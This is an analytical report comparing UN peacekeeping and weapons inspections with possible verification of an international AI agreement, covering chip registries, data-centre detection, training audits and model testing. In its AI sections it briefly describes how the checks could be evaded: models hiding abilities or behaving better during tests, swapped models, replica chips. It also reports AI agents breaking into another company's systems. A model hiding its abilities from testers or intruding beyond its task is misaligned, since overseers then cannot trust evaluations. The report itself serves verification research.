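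Peacekeeping on the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, succeeded for much longer. The two countries did not fight there even in 1982, when they were at war in Lebanon. But after Syria's government fell in December 2024, Israel moved troops into the buffer zone, and the peacekeepers could not stop it. They are still useful there. According to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping chief warns of ‘security vacuum’ as Blue Helmets leave Lebanon* (2026), UN observers have mediated after civilians complained about the Israeli presence, and several detainees have been freed as a result.

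### Why missions are closing

UN and other peace missions had 78,633 people in the field at the end of 2025, down from 160,505 in 2016, according to figures from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, reported in The National's *Global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026). UN missions alone had 53,007, 18% fewer than a year earlier, according to RBC's *В SIPRI зафиксировали снижение роли миротворцев в разрешении конфликтов*. The UN has not started a large new mission since 2014. Secretary-General Guterres told the General Assembly in August 2026 that missions increasingly contain violence instead of carrying out peace agreements, according to Global Issues' *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (2026).

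The UN peacekeeping mission in Mali left in 2023 because it lost the government's consent. The country's military rulers wanted the 13,000 peacekeepers to fight their enemies. When the UN would not take sides, they expelled the mission and turned to Russia. According to Head Topics' *Crise des Casques Bleus*, Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group thinks this gamble failed and security has since deteriorated.

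The UN mission in Western Sahara lost its mandate after the Security Council failed to agree on a new resolution. Morocco claims the territory, and the Polisario Front, an independence movement, contests the claim. The Council had authorised the mission until 31 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *With 11 Members Voting in Favour, 3 Abstaining, Security Council Adopts Resolution* (2025). On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that favoured Moroccan sovereignty, and a Russian draft for a one-year extension fell short of the nine votes it needed. The mandate expired at midnight the next day, according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*. The head of the mission expects the last staff to leave on 31 January 2027, according to Europa Press' *La misión de Naciones Unidas en Sáhara Occidental completará su retirada*, and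 some reports mistakenly give that as the date the mission closed.

Arab News' *UN’s peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026) reports that the American draft would have ended the mission in 2027. Both drafts would have kept the monitors in place longer, but neither passed, so the mission closed at once. The mission never held the referendum it was set up to organise, and the cease-fire collapsed in 2020. Hamish Kinnear, an analyst quoted in AP's *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires*, nevertheless credits it with limiting escalation.

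In August 2025 the United States demanded an end to the UN peacekeeping mission in Lebanon (UNIFIL), and the Security Council compromised on one last renewal, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Funding Cuts, Global Rivalries Are Weakening UN Peacekeeping Worldwide*. Lebanon's leaders had not asked the peacekeepers to leave. Operations are due to stop on 31 December 2026, and the roughly 7,500 soldiers will withdraw between then and September 2027, UA.News' *UN mission in Lebanon to end peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31* reported. Lebanon's president and prime minister fear that nobody will then stop border incidents from turning into clashes. They want another force with a UN mandate, but the Council had not agreed on one by 20 November, according to Kossaify (2026), in *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*.

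Lack of money has shrunk peacekeeping missions that nobody voted to close. The peacekeeping budget was $2 billion short in July 2025, so the UN cut spending on its operations by 15% and their personnel by about a quarter. Troop numbers in the Central African Republic and South Sudan have fallen by about a third. The shortfall does little to explain the closure in Western Sahara, where the mission cost just over $62 million a year.

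### What carries over to AI

Fortna's study of wars between states is the most useful part of this evidence for AI because it covers monitors that rival governments had agreed to accept. The same three kinds of help would matter under an AI agreement.

| How monitors help | After a war | Under an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cost of cheating | Observers notice troops gathering | Inspectors notice chips doing undeclared work |
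| Reduce uncertainty | Investigators establish who fired first | Staff on site confirm that a halted project is still halted |
| Keep accidents from escalating | Local commanders meet after a shooting | Investigators establish whether anyone ordered an attack by an AI agent |

Investigating accidents may be the easiest of these to start with. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Beijing would have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered the attack. A neutral investigation could give Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating. Investigators would need access to the records of one incident, much less than they would need to monitor every large training run.

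Finding a hidden violation of an AI agreement would be harder than most of what peacekeepers do. Peacekeepers mostly respond to complaints, and a country under attack knows it is being attacked. A secret training run has no obvious victim, so inspectors would have to discover it themselves. A cease-fire holds only if each side expects to learn of an attack in time to respond. Similarly, inspections would reassure Washington and Beijing only if neither could gain a decisive lead before the other found out.

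An AI inspectorate would also face the dilemma U Thant faced in 1965. If it publicly accused the United States or China of breaking the treaty, it might lose access to that country's data centres, and if it kept quiet, the other country would stop trusting it. The treaty could reduce this problem by requiring inspectors to publish their findings on fixed dates, so that the head of the agency would not have to decide whether to make them public.

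There is much less evidence that outsiders could impose monitors on a major power. Most of the studies concern civil wars, largely in poorer countries with weak armies. Fortna found that governments with large armies rarely accept peacekeepers in their own civil wars. India, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines resisted peacekeepers at home while taking part in missions elsewhere. Permanent members of the Security Council fought in 17 of her 48 interstate cases, but the UN has never stationed peacekeepers on a permanent member's home territory.

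Korea is probably the closest precedent, because the United States and China fought on opposite sides there. The 1953 armistice barred both sides from building up their weapons. Teams from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were supposed to check compliance at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, much as inspectors might track shipments of chips. The American side accused the North of obstructing the teams and bringing in aircraft by other routes. In 1956 the American-led command made the teams leave the southern ports, and the next year it announced it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons. The armistice has held for more than 70 years, but the monitors could not preserve the arms limit once one side decided it was not worth keeping.

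The recent closures suggest that an inspectorate should not depend on regular renewal. The UN's two oldest missions, in the Middle East and Kashmir, have no end date. Only a Security Council decision could close them, and a veto could block it, whereas in Western Sahara a veto helped to end the mission. A treaty could also give AI inspectors a mandate with no end date, but it could not make governments cooperate. Fortna describes both old missions as largely inactive because Israel and India no longer work with them.

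Rivals can also bypass the Security Council. When the Soviet Union threatened to veto a UN force to monitor the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the two countries and the United States set up their own organisation, the Multinational Force and Observers. It is still in the Sinai, and the three countries pay most of its costs. The United States and China could create something similar for AI, but no country could do for them what the United States did for Egypt and Israel, which was to help pay for the monitors and put pressure on both sides as a much stronger power.

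## How well have international inspectors caught cheating?

Weapons inspectors have to find things a government may be hiding, whereas peacekeepers mostly watch armies, which are hard to hide. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s, and the OPCW has inspected chemical sites since 1997. Both have been good at checking what governments show them, but someone else has usually been first to find what governments hid.

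### How nuclear safeguards work

Every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that has no nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The work has four steps:

- The state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, sends the designs of its nuclear facilities, and reports later changes.
- Inspectors compare the buildings with the designs and measure the material. They count and weigh items, use radiation detectors, and send small samples to laboratories, as the IAEA explains.
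- Seals and cameras keep watch between visits. A broken seal does not prove theft, but inspectors then have to measure again whatever was behind it.
- If the figures do not match, inspectors ask the state to explain. If its answers do not satisfy them, the agency's head reports the problem to the board, on which 35 governments sit.

The agency measures its success against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Timely detection means noticing that this much is missing before the state could turn it into a weapon. IAEA training slides give a goal of one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if it is still in used reactor fuel, and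 a year for material that needs further enrichment. These goals also determine how often inspectors visit.

No measurement is exact. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on the accounts alone, and they also use cameras and seals to check that nothing has left the plant by an unexpected route.

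An IAEA fact sheet from the Covid-19 pandemic lists 230,754 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards at 1,353 facilities and other locations, with 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras. Inspectors spent 14,066 days in the field, about ten per location.

The five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not have to accept IAEA inspections. They have volunteered some civilian sites, and the IAEA draws conclusions only about the ones it selects, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The inspectors' record of detecting cheating therefore comes almost entirely from weaker states.

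### Iraq before and after 1991

In the 1980s inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors, and it was always there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the inspectors had never heard of. The inspectors had no routine right to look there, because their visits covered only the material and facilities Iraq had declared.

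Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War changed that. The Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and an Iraqi defector told American officials about a programme that used giant magnets to separate uranium. The Americans had used this method in the Second World War, and foreign intelligence services had mostly not thought to look for it. In June 1991 guards kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah. The inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September another team found documents on bomb design in Baghdad and refused to give them back, so Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days.

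Iraq later admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to turn its safeguarded reactor fuel into a single bomb. It hoped to finish before inspectors could stop it, but the Gulf War halted the work. Safeguards had for years made it risky to divert this fuel, which was the easier route to a bomb, but they had entirely missed Iraq's secret programme to enrich uranium.

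The IAEA responded with several reforms. In 1992 its board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, including at places a state has not declared. The agency can request one when the state's information is not enough for it to do its job. The board also wanted states to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility, instead of waiting until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, as the old rule allowed. Inspectors began wiping surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles, and the agency made more use of satellite photographs and of intelligence from governments.

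The agency could introduce some of these measures under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, according to an IAEA booklet. The board therefore approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it also declares activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Adoption is voluntary, and about a quarter of states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force at the time of the agency's fact sheet.

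The inspectors later had their greatest success in Iraq. They returned in November 2002, when the American and British governments were claiming that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators then found no nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors, who had wide access, had judged Iraq's nuclear programme more accurately than some of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies.

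### North Korea and South Africa

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste. Their laboratories could tell when the plutonium had been separated because one form of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, which builds up in a sample over time. The results pointed to at least three rounds of separation, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

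In North Korea's case, the inspectors' own work exposed its lie about its plutonium within months. American satellite photographs then revealed two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste that could have shown how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. The agency never found out how much plutonium was missing, though outside estimates ran as high as one or two bombs' worth. It has not since demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state.

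South Africa's disarmament tested whether inspectors can confirm that a government has given up everything it had. It had built six nuclear bombs and secretly dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. Inspectors began work that autumn and had spent more than a year checking the country's enriched uranium when President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that much of it had come from weapons.

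The inspectors then had to show that no bomb material was left over. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, estimated how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared that estimate with what South Africa had declared. The government let them visit any place they asked to see, within reason, and interview people who had worked on the bombs. The inspectors concluded that the figures were consistent. They could not account for every kilogram from old records, so they had to judge whether the declaration was plausible. They could do this only because the government wanted them to succeed.

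### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor. Israel had obtained photographs taken inside the building and concluded that it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Neither Israel nor the United States told the IAEA before the strike, and the United States did not make its evidence public until April 2008.

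By the time inspectors reached the site that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. They still found particles of processed uranium. Syria did not let them return, and the IAEA took until May 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. In 2025, 18 years after the bombing, the agency reported uranium particles at one of three other sites it suspected of links to the reactor.

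Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, complained that Israel had bombed the building before asking questions about it. His complaint was reasonable, since inspectors could have established the truth far more easily while the building was standing. But Syria might well have refused to let them in.

### Iran

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, which American intelligence probably already knew about. When inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003, they found a plant designed to enrich uranium in about 50,000 fast-spinning centrifuges. Iran said it had not yet had to declare the plant because it still followed the old 180-day rule. But the inspectors' samples helped show that Iran had also hidden experiments with nuclear material, which no version of the rules allowed. By November 2003 Iran had acknowledged 18 years of secret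 centrifuge work.

Other governments kept supplying leads. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second Iranian enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days before, apparently because it had learned that the three governments knew. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse. Inspectors following such leads found uranium particles at several places that Iran had never declared.

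Inspectors did much better at declared sites. The 2015 nuclear deal gave them daily access to Natanz and let them monitor uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. They confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. After the United States left the deal, Iran began breaking those limits in 2019, and the inspectors reported each step. On an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023, they found that Iran had changed the connections between its centrifuges without telling them. Samples contained particles enriched to 83.7%, compared with the roughly 90% typically used in weapons.

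Inspectors began to lose access in Iran in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early design information. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement by not cooperating over undeclared material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month.

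Inspectors were due to make their first visit to a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attacks began. They still have not seen it, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Isfahan plant is more important now because the Israeli and American bombing that month destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) noted.

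In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for restoring inspections. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board demanded information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. In February 2026 satellite photographs showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency asked to check the tunnels, but Iran did not let it in. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

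A second chance came on 17 June 2026, when the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement. Three weeks later, President Trump declared the memorandum over. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 describes these events, and the Iranian news site Tabnak published it in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Since the February attacks, Iran has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

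The most important uranium is the 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60% that the IAEA estimates Iran had in June 2025. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. The agency is "not able to conclude" that none has gone to weapons, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This does not mean that any has. Inspectors can no longer rely on seals and cameras to account for the material, so when they return they will have to find it and measure it again.

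Iran says it cannot admit inspectors while the American president threatens to bomb the sites they would visit. Its nuclear chief added on 29 November that the IAEA had no right to demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's fear is reasonable, because an attacker could learn from an inspection report what had survived and where. But that fear does not explain why Iran restricted inspectors in 2021, or why it hid material long before anyone bombed the country. The IAEA says a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but Iran has done so in practice, and the inspectors cannot force their way in.

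### Chemical weapons

The OPCW's task under the Chemical Weapons Convention was more ambitious than the IAEA's, because it had to oversee the complete destruction of an existing type of weapon. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. They destroyed it in special plants while inspectors watched around the clock, so the inspectors were checking superpowers on their own territory for years. The United States destroyed the last of it on 7 July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Despite the delay, overseeing this destruction is probably the greatest achievement of any international inspectorate.

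Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could confirm only what states had declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type Russia had never declared. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

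Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy during a civil war. OPCW experts soon found gaps in the declaration, including traces of nerve agents at places where Syria said it had never made or stored any. Syria amended its declaration many times without resolving most of the problems. In April 2017 its forces used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons, compared with the 27 Syria had declared.

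The inspectors had therefore known for a decade that the declaration was incomplete. They could not find what was missing, because they depended on Syrian officials for documents, interviews and safe travel.

The convention allows for challenge inspections in this situation. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory at short notice. The suspected state has no right to refuse, though it may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. On paper this is much stronger than the IAEA's special inspection, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

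Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it. It may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. The threat of a challenge might still deter cheating, and the record wouldn't show cheating that was deterred. But the threat did not deter Syria. After almost 30 years without a request, making one would look like an extraordinary accusation.

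### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. Its permanent staff is a handful of people in Geneva. Members are supposed to exchange information each year, but many send none, and nobody checks what the others send. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth within a year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists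 found believable, and no inspectorate could visit the site to check.

The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That year, 13 years after Soviet officials first blamed the outbreak on meat, an American-led team of scientists began to investigate in Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had lived or worked along a narrow line downwind of the plant.

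Inspectors might not have uncovered the whole programme. A laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and a small stock of germs can grow into a large one in days. The United States cited this among its reasons for rejecting a draft inspection agreement in 2001. But when British and American experts visited four Soviet laboratories in January 1991, they left convinced that the weapons work was continuing, despite their hosts' attempts to hide it. Visits would probably have made such an enormous programme harder to run, and would at least have tested the official story about the meat.

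### Did the nuclear inspectors succeed or fail?

One argument that the IAEA has failed is that it seldom found secret programmes by itself. Libya, for example, gave up its enrichment programme in December 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States, whose intelligence services had tracked a ship carrying centrifuge parts to the country.

| Hidden activity | Began | Exposed | Main source of the lead |
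|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Defector, after a war |
| North Korea's extra plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | IAEA samples |
| Iran's enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | Opposition group |
| Libya's enrichment | 1990s | 2003 | American and British intelligence |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence |

Inspectors found the first clue in only one of these five cases, while examining a site that North Korea had declared. The reforms of the 1990s did not change this much. Iran and Libya continued their secret nuclear work for years after the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which did not bind them because neither had signed it.

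Relying on national intelligence creates problems. Governments choose what to share, and some of it can be false, as the Niger documents were. An inspected state that suspects spying also has a reason to resist. That suspicion is sometimes justified. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had used UN arms inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping.

The evidence that inspections work is that no state is known to have built a bomb from declared material while inspectors were watching it. India, Israel and Pakistan built theirs outside the NPT, and South Africa built its bombs before joining. North Korea had to expel inspectors in December 2002 before it could use the plutonium in the fuel they were monitoring, which alerted other countries to its plans. Safeguards pushed the other cheaters into building secret duplicate plants, which took years and gave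 intelligence services more to find. The Additional Protocol has also had some effect, as in 2004, when South Korea had just adopted it and disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Safeguards don't fully explain the difference, because many countries never wanted the bomb or relied on American protection instead. But governments might have felt less safe without the bomb if nobody had been checking their neighbours.

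Inspectors seem to have been better at detecting cheating at declared sites than at undeclared ones. A spy agency may find a suspicious building first, but other governments have good reason to doubt its claims, particularly since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Inspectors can settle the matter by visiting the site, but only if the state lets them in, which Iran has not done at Isfahan.

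## Could inspectors check what AI developers are doing?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of bomb material, but that an AI model's capabilities offer nothing similar to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example of such measurement from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector. No instrument can distinguish a dangerous AI model from a harmless one in that way.

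An AI inspector would therefore have to count what goes into a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips are the best input to count because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips for months. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space.

An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. A developer would have to run about 32,000 of them for three months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the US executive order that President Trump revoked. The chips would draw about 32 megawatts, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes, and would need a large building with heavy cooling equipment.

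Few companies can make frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

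### Finding the chips

A registry would record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that the main firms in the supply chain register their plants with a central verifier. This could work well for new chips, but many chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If those chips are as powerful as H100s, that is still about thirty times as many as the 10²⁶ run would need. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch has found the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large buildings.

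Smugglers can falsify paper records, as they did with the shipping documents in the $160 million case that Gomes describes. The chip itself could help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the server.

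*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have built a rudimentary version of this location check for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. It estimates that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An operator could distort the location estimate by delaying replies, using unusually fast connections or taking over one of the servers. The method also cannot track a chip that is switched off, as it would be while being smuggled.

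Satellites can find large data centres that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips, because such a facility needs large water-cooled chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks much like that of other commercial buildings, and a facility with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

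Electricity records have a similar limit. By a 2023 estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's help, which a cheating government could refuse.

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal. Their 10-megawatt limit for satellites is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities.

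### Visiting the sites

Once inspectors know about a site, they can visit it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable" but says it takes a lot of labour. Rivals have accepted very intrusive inspections before. Under the START I nuclear treaty, each side kept inspectors at certain sites around the clock to examine any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

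Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and replacing them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that a company under inspection submit its representatives' names and credentials beforehand, so that inspectors can check them on arrival. Inspectors should also check that the equipment runs.

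Video inspections are cheaper than visits, and an inspector can ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. But AI can now generate convincing live video, so Avellar and Grunewald rate remote checks below visits. They also propose asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. This should cost little, because data centres already replace faulty chips, about 9 in every 2,000 a year in one American study.

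A visit shows whether the chips are there, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

### Checking what the chips did

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into four claims that a verifier would have to confirm:

- The developer ran the jobs it declared, as it described them.
- Those jobs followed the rules.
- The known data centres did no large jobs that nobody declared.
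- There are no large hidden data centres or networks of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four, so even excellent checks on declared training do little good if it can hide a data centre.

To support the first claim, developers could save snapshots of a model as it trains. The verifier would pick one, rerun the training up to the next snapshot with the declared data and code, and check whether the results match. This would reveal a false record without repeating the whole run. But the developer might design data or code that passes the test while hiding something, and researchers have not yet found a reliable way to catch this.

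To check the third claim, the verifier would estimate from power meters how much computation the chips did, then subtract the declared jobs. Small errors matter, as they do in a plutonium plant. In a data centre that performs 10²⁶ operations in three months, a 5% error is 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

More exact methods would intercept the data passing between the chips or have the chips keep secure logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Inspectors would still need to check the evidence against the rules, and the method does not cover undeclared chips.

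Employees can help inspectors check all four claims. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. If a secret project were that large, many people would have a chance to report it. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little new technology, but a government could use a small, carefully vetted team to reduce the risk of a leak. It will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

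### Testing finished models

Tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help plan a cyberattack, but they are much weaker evidence that it can't, because testers may not find the right questions. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because such tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Developers might also recognise a test and make the model behave better during it. The tested model may also differ from the one in use, so the verifier has to check that they are the same.

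Companies and government institutes already test models regularly, although a result is easier to doubt when the company chose its own evaluator. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested a model confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

The table separates methods that people have used from those that are still designs.

| Check | How far it has got | How a cheat could defeat it |
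|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Used for American export controls | Replicas or false identities |
| Satellite search | Used to find large data centres | Small or disguised sites |
| Model tests | In regular use; one confidential pilot | Hiding abilities or swapping models |
| Timing a chip's replies | Prototype | Distorted delays |
| Whistleblower schemes | Precedents in other fields | A small, loyal team |
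| Random chip returns | Proposal | Returning a replica or relabelled chip |
| Worldwide chip registry | Proposal | Chips already unaccounted for |
| Rerunning training and metering power | Design with unsolved problems | Faked data or small hidden jobs |
| Intercepting data between chips | Design; suitable devices still needed | Tampering with the devices |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build several largely independent sets of checks, each able to detect violations on its own. But they expect determined governments to get around the technical checks until research advances considerably. They knew of a $4.1 million grant in 2024 for one such technology and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025, which is very little for equipment that would have to withstand attack by a major power.

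### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

Many people have asked whether AI needs its own IAEA. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, asked a narrower question. She took 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She considered how hard it would be to build, whether governments would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. Many of the agency's tools measure nuclear material, but several do not depend on radioactivity at all. She discusses three examples:

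- **Open-source database: high feasibility.** The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check what it finds. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reports: medium feasibility.** States can tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI developers already publish reports on their new models and could add incidents and audit results, but only if they choose to.
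- **Inventory lists: low feasibility.** States must give the IAEA an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility. Data centres could give an agency a confidential list of their chips and other equipment, but no agency has the power to demand one.

The easiest tools to introduce are probably not the most useful. The IAEA uses public information mainly to check what states and inspectors have already told it. With a database of AI news, there would be no declarations to check, and in voluntary reports, developers may leave out whatever they want to hide. The inventory would reveal the most, and it is rated low mainly for legal rather than technical reasons. Data-centre operators already keep records of their equipment, and a treaty could create the missing legal duty to hand them over.

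The IAEA's greatest strength is that it compares independent sources, and Krawec recommends the same for AI. If an operator lists 20,000 chips but the chip registry shows that it bought 30,000, inspectors know to look for the other 10,000.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A stock count can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that an AI model has been copied, because the original stays in place. Running a stolen copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model, so chip inspections can help control the development of models much more than their spread.

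Harmless and dangerous projects also use the same chips. Enrichment plants have peaceful uses too, but inspectors can measure how far the uranium has been enriched. A data centre's power consumption may help them distinguish training a model from everyday use, but they can't use it to determine whether the model is for designing medicines or breaking into computers.

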